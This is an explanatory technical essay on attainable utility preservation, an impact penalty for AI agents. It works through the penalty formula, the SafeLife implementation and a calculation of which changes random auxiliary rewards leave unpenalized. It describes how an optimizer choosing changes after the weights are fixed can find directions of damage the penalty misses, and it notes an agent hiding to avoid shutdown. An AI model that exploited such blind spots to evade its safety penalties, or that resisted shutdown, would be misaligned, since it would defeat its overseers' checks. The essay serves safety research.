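# What randomly chosen auxiliary rewards fail to register when an AI agent's impact is penalized

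## Impact penalties and the random goals they rely on

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI agent's action changes its surroundings. Designers subtract this score from the agent's reward to give it a reason to do its job without damaging those surroundings. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced an impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP scores an action by how much it alters the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which the designer may pick at random. Some changes to the world don't affect the agent's ability to pursue any goal in the set, so the penalty for them is close to zero, however much people mind them.

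### Why designers do not just list what to avoid

Suppose a robot assembles widgets in a factory, and its designer gives it a primary reward of one point per widget. The reward has no term for the conveyor belt, so if breaking the belt is the quickest way to finish a widget, a robot that maximizes the reward will break it. The designer can add a penalty for broken belts, but the robot might also spill paint or hit a worker. Every action has many effects, and nobody can write a penalty in advance for each of the bad ones. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) treats this as a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room and kicks a credit card under the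 fridge because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is relatively easy to specify, since the designer built the robot for the task and has thought about it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen.

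Presumably some reward function, the true reward, gets both parts right. For the factory robot, it would be something like "assemble widgets, and don't spill the paint, break the belt or injure anyone", continued at great length. Nobody can write it out, but the concept helps explain what makes a side effect bad. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) suggest that a negative side effect is one that reduces the potential value for the unknown true reward. If the robot wastes a morning pacing the factory floor, the designer can fix its reward and start again, but fixing the reward won't restore a belt the robot has smashed.

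AUP tries to measure directly how much the robot's actions remove future options. A simpler method would penalize any difference from how the factory looked at the start, but it would give the same penalty for sliding a crate across the floor as for wedging it permanently in a corner, even though only the wedged crate removes options.

### The formula

AUP comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states, or to states and actions. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two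 steps later, and a point at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The *attainable utility* of a reward function in a given state is the largest total discounted reward that the agent could still collect from there. The *Q-function* gives the expected total if the agent takes a particular action now and then does as well as it can for that reward function. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, says more simply that Q-values measure how well you can achieve your goals (2021). The *no-op*, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing.

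To use AUP, the designer picks a finite collection of auxiliary reward functions, the *auxiliary set* 𝓡. The robot never earns any of these rewards. They serve only to compute a penalty, and calling them "goals" is shorthand. The version that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, a game-like test environment, starts from the change in Q-value for each of the n rewards in 𝓡. For reward number i, in state s and for action a, that change is

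$$d_i = Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The formula then replaces the primary reward R with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_n|}{n}$$

The agent's reward is the primary reward minus a penalty weighted by λ. The penalty is the average, across the auxiliary rewards, of how much taking action *a* rather than doing nothing would change what the agent could still achieve, ignoring the sign of each change. The 2019 formula also divided the summed differences by a scale term, such as the total that the agent could attain across the set after doing nothing. The SafeLife version drops this term, so a designer who has found a good λ for one formula learns little about which λ would suit the other.

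The formula compares each action with doing nothing now, from the current state, rather than with a world in which the robot never acted. Turner and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal. The vase is broken in the world where the robot never acted, so if that world were the baseline, the robot could rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then throw the vase away to reduce its penalty. The step-by-step comparison removes that incentive and guarantees that doing nothing incurs no penalty. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which Lindner and colleagues point out is not true for a car on a highway.

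The absolute value is there because of shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off. If it does nothing, it can soon achieve nothing; if it hides, it keeps all its abilities. Measured against the no-op, hiding is a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would let it through. (Even the absolute value fails here if the robot could pause for one step and still hide afterwards. The 2019 experiments dealt with that by comparing longer stretches of simulated inaction.)

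### A small case

Suppose the widget robot stands in front of a press and has one chance to deliver its widget, with γ = 0.9. It can push straight through, wrecking the press and earning a primary reward of 1, or it can go around the press, arrive later and earn 0.8.

The auxiliary set contains two rewards unrelated to widgets. One gives a point for every step in which a lamp on the press is lit. The lamp is lit now and stays lit unless the press breaks. The other gives a point for every step the robot spends on a yellow square, which is one step behind the robot. If the robot does nothing now, it can reach the square one step later than if it moved there at once, so the Q-value of doing nothing is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both routes forward take the robot one step further from the square, so the Q-value of either is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

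| Action | Primary reward | Q-value, lamp | Q-value, square | Average change from no-op | AUP reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Push through the press | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | (10 + 0.9)/2 = 5.45 | 0.455 |
| Go round | 0.8 | 10 | 8.1 | (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 | 0.755 |

The penalty changes the robot's best move from wrecking the press to going round it, though neither auxiliary reward has anything to do with the value of presses. Going round is also penalized, because walking changes what the robot can reach and how soon. Ordinary harmless actions therefore carry a small penalty, here 0.45. A change *registers* when it raises the penalty clearly above that background level.

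The result depends on λ. Below 0.04 the robot does best by wrecking the press, and above about 1.78 the penalty on walking outweighs the reward for the delivery, so it does best by standing still. The range of workable values is wide in this example because the numbers are convenient. In practice, Lindner and colleagues warn, a designer who lowers λ step by step may go straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still lists the lack of a principled way to set λ among the original method's limitations, along with the need to compute the auxiliary Q-functions and the absence of formal guarantees on how often the agent does harm.

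### Why the goals may be random

The true reward need not be in the auxiliary set, and random rewards carry no information about it. The penalty relies on the hypothesis that goals are correlated, so an action that ruins many of them will probably also ruin the unknown true one. Breaking a machine hinders many goals, because it could have made many kinds of widget, and spilling paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. In the AXRP interview, Turner explained the intuition by saying that if you die, you can't pursue any goal. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable utility is so heavily correlated across reward functions that even one random reward can stand in for the rest.

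Turner and colleagues are right to say "suspect." Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal account of why the method should work. The 2022 paper supplies part of one. It describes a game in which the agent learns the true reward only after a delay, and proves that the best policy until then trades off expected reward now against the average ability to pursue whatever the true reward turns out to be. This is a good reason to keep many goals within reach, but it doesn't derive AUP, and Turner and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also scored agents on 1,000 random rewards the agents had never observed, treating each as the true reward, revealed by the designer after ten steps. The AUP agent beat an unpenalized agent on 78% of them in one small gridworld and on 49% in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. So the correlation looks like a tendency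 whose strength varies with the environment.

What a random auxiliary reward registers also depends on the family of reward functions it is drawn from. Filan raised the example of a gas. People care about its temperature and pressure, so a penalty built from rewards for the positions of single molecules would measure the wrong things. Turner replied that the auxiliary rewards should have the same format as the primary reward, which probably means one that divides the world into objects and features. That seems sensible, but it requires someone to choose a family of reward functions before drawing one. If no reward in the family depends on some part of the world, no draw will protect that part unless damage there also changes what the agent can do elsewhere.

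### Coverage gaps, and two failures that resemble them

A *coverage gap* is a kind of change that matters but that the auxiliary set does not register. In the factory, spilling solvent is one. Suppose the robot has a third route to the bench, slightly quicker than the clean detour, on which it knocks a drum of solvent into the floor drain. The primary reward for this route is 0.9. The lamp stays lit and the yellow square is as far off as before, so the average change is 0.45, the same as for the clean detour. At λ = 0.1 the AUP reward is 0.855, against 0.755 for the clean detour, so the route that spills the solvent now scores highest.

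Changing λ does not help. The two detours carry the same penalty, so the dirty one scores 0.1 higher at every λ, and once λ passes 2 the robot's best action is to do nothing. Adding a third auxiliary reward that pays a point for every step in which the drain is clean does help, because the spill changes that reward's Q-value by 10. The penalty on the dirty detour rises to (0 + 0.9 + 10)/3, or about 3.6, while the penalty on the clean one drops to 0.3. The gap therefore comes from the choice of auxiliary rewards, and a designer can find it only by asking what those rewards depend on. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues leave to future work a version of this problem in which an agent may have effects far away from it that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

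A penalty can also register a change but give it the wrong weight. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some possible waste products are harmless, like oxygen, and others are toxic. The system's best choice may be a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic. The penalty counts every kilogram, but it counts a kilogram of poison the same as a kilogram of oxygen. AUP can have the same fault, since it averages the auxiliary rewards with equal weights. In the factory, a robot that burned out the bulb in the lamp, and could not replace it, would be penalized as much as one that wrecked the press. Putting more information about what people value into the rewards would fix this, but Lindner and colleagues note that it brings back the risk of specifying those values wrongly.

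Bad Q-value estimates are a separate problem. The table above used exact Q-values, which a designer can compute for a world with a few dozen states. SafeLife has billions of states, so a trained neural network estimates the Q-values. Suppose such a network had seen few broken presses and put the lamp's Q-value after a collision at 9.6 instead of 0. The penalty for wrecking the press would fall from 5.45 to 0.65, barely above the penalty for walking, even though the set contains a reward that depends on the press. From the outside, this error is hard to distinguish from a coverage gap. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) made a similar complaint, that when richer auxiliary rewards came with badly learned Q-functions, the experiments could not separate the effects of the two.

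The two problems need different fixes. More or better training can bring the estimate of 9.6 down towards 0, which restores the penalty on the wrecked press. Even perfect training would not help with the solvent in the drain, because the exact Q-values there are the same as on the clean detour.

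## Building a random auxiliary set in SafeLife, and what each step discards

In the factory examples, the auxiliary rewards were a lamp and a yellow square, so it was easy to see what they depended on. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues instead used a training procedure to produce the auxiliary reward, and the result is a number with no description of what it depends on. To find out what such a reward may fail to register, a designer can check what information each step of the procedure discards.

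### The rules of SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced SafeLife as a test of whether agents disturb things that their reward ignores. Each level is a grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that walks off the right side comes back on the left. The cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbors, counting diagonals. At every time step:

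- a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life;
- a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies;
- every other cell stays as it is.

A two-by-two block of living cells is stable because each cell has three living neighbors. If the agent removes one cell and walks away, the cell grows back. If the agent removes two, the other two die and the block is permanently gone. So similar actions can have very different consequences, and the difference appears only later.

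The agent can move one cell in any of four directions, create or destroy a living cell next to it in those directions, or do nothing. It observes a 25 by 25 window centered on itself. No cell next to the agent can come to life or die on its own. Wainwright and Eckersley added this rule because a lone cell would otherwise die before the agent could place a second one beside it, but it also lets the agent disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. Levels may contain walls, crates that the agent can push, trees (living cells that never die) and spawners, which create living yellow cells at random. Even one spawner makes a level unpredictable. A newborn cell takes the color of most of its parents, so a pattern's color indicates where it came from.

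In "append" tasks the agent earns three points for each new living cell on a blue goal square, and in "prune" tasks it earns one point for each red cell it removes. It loses those points if its work is undone. Green patterns don't affect its points. The agent should leave them alone, and the side effect score measures how much it disturbs them. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to penalize damage to green cells directly, because a penalty used in training must not favor cells of any particular color.

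### Why not give every state its own random reward?

In the older method, which Turner and colleagues used in their small gridworlds, each auxiliary reward function assigned a separate random number between 0 and 1 to every state. They used 30 such functions by default. They learned the Q-functions in a table with one entry for each state and action, starting with 4,000 episodes of random exploration. A reward function of this kind covers every state and almost never gives two states the same number.

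SafeLife has too many states for an agent to learn Q-functions for rewards drawn independently for each state. Even an agent that reached a new state at every one of five million training steps would cover only half a percent of a billion states. Neural networks can usually estimate values for unvisited states from similar ones, but that fails when adding one cell to a board gives it an unrelated reward. Turner judged that learning such Q-functions would take an extreme number of samples.

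So the reward had to be one that a network could learn, which in practice means one that gives similar boards similar values. This has a drawback that the older method didn't have, because some boards that the procedure treats as similar will differ in ways that matter.

The replacement has three phases.

| Training steps | What happens | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | The agent acts at random, and an autoencoder then trains on the pictures | 8 levels, 1 latent dimension |
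| Next 1 million | A network learns the Q-function of the auxiliary reward | γ = 0.97 |
| Last 3.9 million | The agent trains on the penalized reward | λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1 |

The total is five million steps, the same as for an agent without a penalty. Each trial took about eight hours on a GPU, compared with six for the unpenalized agent.

### Random play supplies the pictures

The agent first picks actions uniformly at random for 12,500 steps, or about a dozen full-length episodes, in each of the eight levels. Random play needs no knowledge of the task, so the auxiliary reward can't contain hints about what the designer wants.

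Collecting boards with a random agent also limits what the autoencoder trains on. Wainwright and Eckersley note that even a random agent can finish the destruction task given enough time, so the pictures should include plenty of broken patterns but little skilled construction. In one of their example levels, the best play is to push crates up to a spawner and fence it in. With nine actions available, a random agent hits on any particular sequence of ten about once in 3.5 billion tries. Many sequences would work, so the real odds are better, but they are still poor over 12,500 steps. Turner's thesis, in an argument about power, describes an extreme case: a state with an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead anywhere unusual. An agent that acts at random there will almost certainly never find them.

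The encoder still outputs a number for a board unlike any in its training data, but nothing in the training makes that number meaningful. I infer this loss from the procedure. Turner and colleagues don't report it, and their experiments never varied the amount of exploration by itself. One reviewer of their paper asked how more or less exploration would change the auxiliary reward, and another doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in realistic settings. The second worry seems to me more serious outside a simulator, since a factory robot that acts at random for 100,000 steps will do much of the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent.

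### The screen shrinks and loses its color

The raw picture shows a view of 25 by 25 cells at 14 by 14 pixels per cell, which makes it 350 by 350 pixels. With three color values per pixel, it contains 367,500 numbers. Turner and colleagues reduced its size by averaging the pixels within blocks and converting the three color values into a single intensity.

Averaging removes any detail smaller than a block. If a block spans two cells and only one is alive, its average is the same whichever one it is. The paper doesn't give the block size, so a designer who wants to know how much detail remains has to look in the released code.

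Converting to intensity discards color, though a bright color and a dark one still differ. If the conversion takes a plain average of the red, green and blue values, a pure red cell and a pure green cell come out the same. A weighted average would distinguish those two but make some other pair of colors identical. In SafeLife, color is often the only difference between a pattern the agent should remove and one it should leave alone.

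Turner and colleagues used the reduced pictures for the auxiliary reward and SafeLife's own internal description of the board for all other learning. Even for the auxiliary reward, the reduction loses less information than it seems to, because the Q-function depends on future pictures as well as the present one. Yellow cells around a spawner grow back after a disturbance and most green patterns don't, so disturbing one leads to different later pictures than disturbing the other, and a Q-function can reflect that. A change in color alone is clearly lost. If the agent replaces a green block with a gray one of the same shape and brightness, the picture stays the same at that step and at every later one, although all the green cells are gone. This follows from the conversion Turner and colleagues describe, though they don't mention it.

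The window also leaves out any cells beyond its edge, but it covers 625 of the 676 cells on the benchmark's 26 by 26 boards. Far more would be out of view in a warehouse or a city, so levels of this size hardly test the worry about distant effects that Turner and colleagues left to future work.

### One number for each picture

An autoencoder pairs an encoder network, which compresses a picture into a few numbers, with a decoder network, which approximately rebuilds the picture from them. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt picture close to the original. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a range of likely values instead of a single value, which keeps the values for similar pictures close together. Turner and colleagues used a version designed for pixel values anywhere between 0 and 1, with one latent dimension. After training, they dropped the decoder and used the encoder's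 output as the auxiliary reward.

This step discards more than any other. Even if every cell were either alive or dead, a 25 by 25 window would have about 10^188 possible patterns, while a 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so huge numbers of boards must share a code. Which differences survive depends on the training objective, which rewards good reconstruction on average. Encoding large, frequent differences in brightness reduces the average error most, so the code will probably track those. A single missing cell barely affects that error. With eight levels in the data, the code might even mostly encode which level the picture comes from, and then very little that the agent does within a level would change it.

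Turner and colleagues report a milder form of this problem. They suspect that one dimension can't properly encode many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn. A reader raised the stronger form in the comments on the post announcing the paper, arguing that the autoencoder would probably miss small changes that matter, such as the death of one person in a crowded world. Turner, who invented the method, replied that he didn't know what the autoencoder was doing well enough to make a prediction, except that smaller changes in attainable utility are harder to detect. He expected distance to be the bigger problem. His uncertainty about the autoencoder matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the penalty, because the autoencoder supplies its only auxiliary reward.

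The reward's direction is also arbitrary. Reconstruction works equally well whether the encoder outputs high or low numbers for crowded boards, so one training run may produce a reward for filling the board and another a reward for emptying it. With one latent dimension, the randomness comes from this variation between training runs, since Turner and colleagues used the encoder's output directly and drew no random weights.

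The supplement gives the length of the autoencoder's training as 100 epochs (passes through the data) in its text but 50 in its table of settings. Turner's thesis reprints both figures. With 100,000 pictures in batches of 64, they correspond to about 156,000 and 78,000 updates. The code has one dimension in either case, so the discrepancy affects how well it fits the random-play pictures, not how much information it can hold.

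### Learning the Q-function

Over the next million steps, Turner and colleagues estimated the Q-function of the auxiliary reward by training an agent to maximize the number the encoder outputs, ignoring the primary task. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small updates, and modified it to learn a value for each action.

The formula calls for the Q-values of the best possible policy. The network estimates them from a policy trained for only a million steps, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the learned function is a stand-in. In a note later added to the web version of their post, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. A reward shapes what an agent learns, but the agent need not end up pursuing it. If the auxiliary policy never discovered a way to raise the encoder's output, losing that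 option would not change the penalty.

The Q-value estimates are also likely to be less accurate for actions that the auxiliary policy rarely took, and the penalty uses those estimates too. PPO's bonus for varied behavior is 0.01 during this phase, compared with 0.1 for training on the main task. A smaller bonus lets the policy start favoring certain actions sooner, which leaves less data about the others. This is inferred from the settings, and the paper does not test it.

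The discount factor reduces the weight of delayed effects. At γ = 0.97, a difference in auxiliary reward loses half its weight after 23 steps and about 95% after 100, in levels that can run for 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley had picked 0.97 because it helped agents learn the main task. A higher value made exploration difficult, since an agent's future gains and losses tended to cancel out, and a lower one left agents stuck protecting what they had. Turner and colleagues used the same value for the auxiliary reward, so a setting chosen for task performance also determines how soon damage must appear to count. In the gridworlds, by contrast, γ was 0.996 and episodes ended within 20 steps, so discounting removed less than 8% of any effect.

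### Fixing the Q-function and training the agent

For the last 3.9 million steps the Q-network stays as it is, while a new agent trains on the primary reward minus the penalty. The gridworld method kept updating its auxiliary tables as the agent learned. That is harder with PPO, which learns from the actions of the policy it is currently training, so an agent busy with the main task produces the wrong data for the auxiliary one. Turner and colleagues suggest that algorithms able to learn from another policy's experience could train both at once. (Their pseudocode, read literally, does return to auxiliary training in an outer loop. The thesis states that the network is fixed.)

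A fixed network can't adjust to later changes. If the factory installs a new machine, the Q-values near it are guesses based on a floor without it. The same applies to situations that the new agent creates by being better at the task than its predecessors. The paper doesn't list this among its limits, and its experiments were unlikely to reveal it, because Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels used to train them. In the one task that changed partway, agents started on easier levels without spawners before moving to levels with them, but the autoencoder and the auxiliary network had both trained on the two kinds beforehand.

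The penalty weight λ rises linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. (One sentence about the later parameter tests gives the start as 0.01, but the rest of the description uses 0.001.) The gradual rise lets the agent learn the task first and then learn to do it with less disturbance. Turner and colleagues explain that if the penalty is too heavy too soon, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The schedule gives up protection during training, since λ is still only about 0.026 a million steps into this phase. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the method affects the policy the agent ends up with, and that the agent can make serious mistakes while learning it.

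### A random projection in place of the autoencoder

Turner and colleagues also tried AUPproj, a version without the autoencoder. It draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the reduced picture, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. With no autoencoder to train, it needs no random play, so the agent trains on the penalized reward for four million steps instead of 3.9 million.

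This projection doesn't depend on what a random agent happens to come across. It still loses color and fine detail, and it still produces only one number. Because all the weights are positive, that number mostly follows total brightness. Suppose each cell takes up one pixel and living cells have brightness 1. Adding 24 living cells raises the reward by about 12, since the average weight is one half. Moving 24 living cells changes it by only about 2, because some land on larger weights and others on smaller ones. The projection therefore responds far more to growth and destruction than to rearrangement. In the experiments it generally did worse than the autoencoder, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the encoder may supply more structure.

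### More than one latent dimension

With Z latent dimensions the encoder outputs Z numbers, z₁ to z_Z. Turner and colleagues combined them into a reward with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{aux}} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_Z z_Z$$

"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" tested encoders with 1, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions. Extra dimensions let the encoder keep more information about the board, but each auxiliary reward still adds them up into one number, and a reward built from more dimensions was harder to learn.

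Drawing several sums recovers less of what one sum loses than a designer might hope, because the rule for the weights makes them all positive, and two lists of positive numbers tend to resemble each other. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For two sets of weights drawn this way, it is about 0.75 when Z is large, since the average product of two independent weights is 1/4 and the average square of one weight is 1/3. Drawing the weights from −1 to 1 would bring it close to 0.

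With a single latent dimension, drawing more auxiliary rewards adds no new information about the board, because every reward is the same encoder output or a rescaled copy of it. Turner and colleagues tested sets of 2, 4 and 8 rewards at that default setting, so by their own description the larger sets only added more estimates of one Q-function.

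## Calculating which changes leave no trace in the penalty

A designer can count the changes that a set of auxiliary rewards fails to register, at least in a simplified case. This case assumes that every auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of features of the world, and that the robot always follows the same policy (its rule for choosing actions) after the action in question. AUP doesn't meet the second assumption, because each Q-function is calculated for the policy that is best for its own reward. The count is still useful because it shows how little protection the number of rewards alone provides.

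### The count for linear rewards

Three features describe the factory, each equal to 1 or 0 at every step: the lamp is lit, the robot is on the yellow square, and the drain is clean. The fixed policy is to go to the yellow square and stay there. An action's *successor features*, written ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature over all future steps (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016, *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.9, doing nothing gives ψ = (10, 9, 10), and the detour that spills the solvent gives ψ = (10, 8.1, 0). *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes successor features as a summary of the feature directions that the agent's path is expected to visit.

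If a reward pays a fixed amount for each feature, its Q-value is the same weighted sum of these totals, because it makes no difference whether one adds up over time first or over features first. Subtracting the no-op gives

$$d_i = w_i \cdot \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \psi(s,a) - \psi(s,\varnothing)$$

Here w_i is the list of weights in auxiliary reward i, and Δ is the change in expected future features. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For the solvent route, Δ is (0, −0.9, −10). The lamp reward has weights (1, 0, 0) and the square reward has weights (0, 1, 0), so their differences are 0 and −0.9, as in the first section.

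A change does not affect the penalty if w_i · Δ = 0 for every reward in the set. With d features (d_i is still a difference in Q-values), each reward gives one equation in d unknowns. Each equation removes at most one dimension, so k rewards leave at least d − k independent directions in which the future can change without affecting the penalty. In the factory, the drain is the one free direction left by three features and two rewards.

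Random weights still leave some changes unpenalized, but different ones. Suppose the two rewards have weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3). Both now depend on the drain, so spilling the solvent produces a large penalty. The unpenalized direction is now (1, −2, 1), since 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The robot gets no penalty for adding one unit to the lamp total and one to the drain total while taking two from the square total. In general, if the weights come from a continuous distribution, a change with no penalty has to alter at least k + 1 features, in proportions that cancel. A robot that breaks one thing and changes nothing else will get some penalty, though perhaps a very small one.

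Unpenalized changes need not be harmful. Let v be the list of weights in the true reward, so that a change Δ does −v · Δ of harm to people. If v is a linear combination of the auxiliary weight vectors, every unpenalized change is harmless. Otherwise, at least one does harm. When the auxiliary weight vectors point in random directions, linear combinations of k of them capture on average a share k/d of the squared length of v, where d is the number of features. If each of the 625 cells in SafeLife's window is a feature and there is a single auxiliary reward, the share is 1/625, and the worst unpenalized change does about 99.9% as much harm as the worst change of the same size, penalized or not.

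Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward function can be written in the linear form, since a designer can always add the reward itself as a feature. The derivation is therefore general, but d can then grow as large as the number of states.

### The ceiling set by the latent dimensions

In SafeLife, the rewards are weighted sums of the encoder's Z outputs rather than of the cells, so the relevant totals are the discounted sums of each output's future values. Under the fixed policy, two actions with the same Z totals have the same Q-value for every reward built on that encoder. The penalty can therefore register changes in at most Z independent directions, however large k is.

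As a rough estimate, if each latent dimension were a weighted sum of the 625 cells, then with 64 dimensions and eight rewards, at least 617 independent directions of change would leave the penalty unchanged. Drawing more rewards would lower that minimum to 561 and no further. With one latent dimension, the minimum would be 624 for any number of rewards. A real encoder is nonlinear, so the changes that leave the penalty unchanged lie along curved surfaces instead of straight directions, but futures that agree in all Z totals still have identical penalties, however many rewards are drawn.

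### Changes fixed in advance and changes chosen afterwards

A single random reward is still useful for detecting damage that doesn't depend on how its weights were drawn, even though it leaves 624 of 625 directions of change unpenalized.

If each weight is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the response w · Δ to a change Δ of length 1 chosen beforehand also follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the change's direction or the number of features. The response falls between −0.1 and 0.1 about 8% of the time. The responses of five independent rewards all fall in that range about 3 times in a million, and those of ten rewards about once in a hundred billion. If a designer listed a billion different changes and then drew ten rewards, there would be only about a 1% chance that any change on the list would fall in that range for all ten. This is the best argument for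 random auxiliary rewards, and it applies well to accidents.

The argument fails once the choice of change depends on the weights. With five rewards and 625 features, an optimizer that picks the change after the rewards are fixed has at least 620 independent directions that don't affect the penalty. The 3-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to this optimizer, because it was calculated for a change picked without regard to the weights.

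Computer scientists have studied the same contrast in *linear sketches*. A linear sketch reduces a long list of numbers to k weighted sums, then uses them to estimate a property of the list, such as its Euclidean length. In the simplified case, AUP's penalty is such an estimator, since with normal weights the average absolute response is about 0.8 times the length of Δ. Hardt and Woodruff proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (2012) that any linear sketch can be made to fail with a modest number of adaptively chosen inputs, even when k is nearly as large as the list. Cohen and Stemmer quantified this limit in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026). At a fixed accuracy, k random measurements can handle a number of inputs that grows exponentially with k if the inputs are chosen in advance, but only about k² if each input may depend on earlier answers. No other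 way of using the measurements improves on k² by more than logarithmic factors.

The attacker in Cohen and Stemmer's proof never learns the weights and works only from the answers. An agent in training is in a loosely similar position, because it receives the penalty as part of its reward at every step. However, the attacker can submit any list of numbers, while a robot can only make changes that its body and surroundings allow. The robot also searches for reward rather than for errors in the estimate.

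If every change a robot could make were a mixture of ten basic ones, ten random rewards would leave none of its changes unpenalized, even with a million features. Gordon's theorem, which *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) states in plain terms, covers less regular sets. A random subspace usually misses a thin set once the number of equations defining the subspace exceeds the square of the set's Gaussian width, a measure of how far the set extends in a typical random direction. When the auxiliary rewards have normally distributed weights, each of the k rewards supplies one equation, the subspace contains the unpenalized changes, and the thin set contains the harmful changes the agent can make. Vershynin (2014) notes in *Estimation in high dimensions* that a set can occupy all the dimensions of a space and still have a small "effective dimension", as the set of lists with few nonzero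 entries does.

So k has to exceed the effective dimension of the harmful changes within the agent's reach, which may be far below d. The designer doesn't know that dimension, and it presumably rises as the agent becomes more skilled, because the agent can then produce new combinations of changes.

### What happens when all the weights are positive

Normal weights favor no direction, but the uniform weights between 0 and 1 that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife favor one heavily. Such a weight has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so the expected squared response to a change in the latent totals is

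$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot\Delta)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_Z\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(\Delta_1^2+\dots+\Delta_Z^2\right)$$

With two latent dimensions, a change of length 1 can raise both totals by 0.71, or raise one by 0.71 and lower the other by 0.71. In the first case, the expected squared response is 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. In the second, the first term is zero, so the expected squared response is 1/12, one-seventh as large. The chance of a response below 0.1 is 1% in the first case and 26% in the second.

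The ratio is 3Z + 1, so it grows with the size of the encoder. At Z = 64 it is 193, and one of the 64 directions accounts for about three quarters of the total sensitivity. That direction has no inherent meaning, because the sign of each encoder output is arbitrary. Flipping the sign of one output turns a change that raises both outputs into one that raises one and lowers the other. The same physical damage could therefore receive very different penalties in two training runs.

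The older gridworld method also drew a number between 0 and 1 for each state, but this caused little bias. Turner shows in the thesis that a policy's discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ). If an action leads to more visits to some states, it must lead to fewer visits to others, so the entries of Δ add up to zero and the term that causes the bias disappears. (Ending the episode is an exception, since all visits then stop.) The encoder's outputs have no fixed sum. Drawing the weights between −1 and 1 would give both changes in the example an expected squared response of 1/3. The problem doesn't arise with SafeLife's default of one latent dimension.

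### Where the linear picture fails

Turner and colleagues found that five auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect in one of the 2019 gridworlds, and they used only one in SafeLife. The count above implies that AUP should have done very poorly with such small sets, but it leaves out two things about how values arise.

One is that all the rewards share the same dynamics. The entries of Δ can't vary freely, because one event often changes many of them and some changes last much longer than others. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied the values of randomly drawn rewards under a fixed policy. If the rewards have covariance Σ (a table of how much they vary and vary together across states), the values have covariance

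$$\Psi\,\Sigma\,\Psi^{\top}, \qquad \Psi = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}$$

where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Even if the rewards treat all states alike, with Σ = I, the values do not.

If a difference in reward keeps a fraction p of its size at each step, its total over the whole future, as computed by Ψ, is 1/(1 − γp) times its initial size. At γ = 0.97, a permanent difference comes to about 33 times its initial size, and one that halves at each step comes to less than twice. A random reward therefore gives much more weight to lasting damage than to temporary disturbance, although nobody designed it to. I think this explains AUP's success with small sets better than anything in the weights themselves.

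The other omission is that AUP uses the best policy for each reward. Suppose the set contains only the reward for standing on the yellow square, one step behind the robot, and the robot is about to take an action that breaks its own wheel. If the fixed policy is to stay put, the robot never reaches the square whether or not the wheel breaks, so the difference is 0. Under the best policy, breaking the wheel lowers the attainable total from 9 to 0. A flat battery or a locked door in the way would have the same effect, so the reward's optimal value depends on wheels, batteries and doors even though the reward itself doesn't include them.

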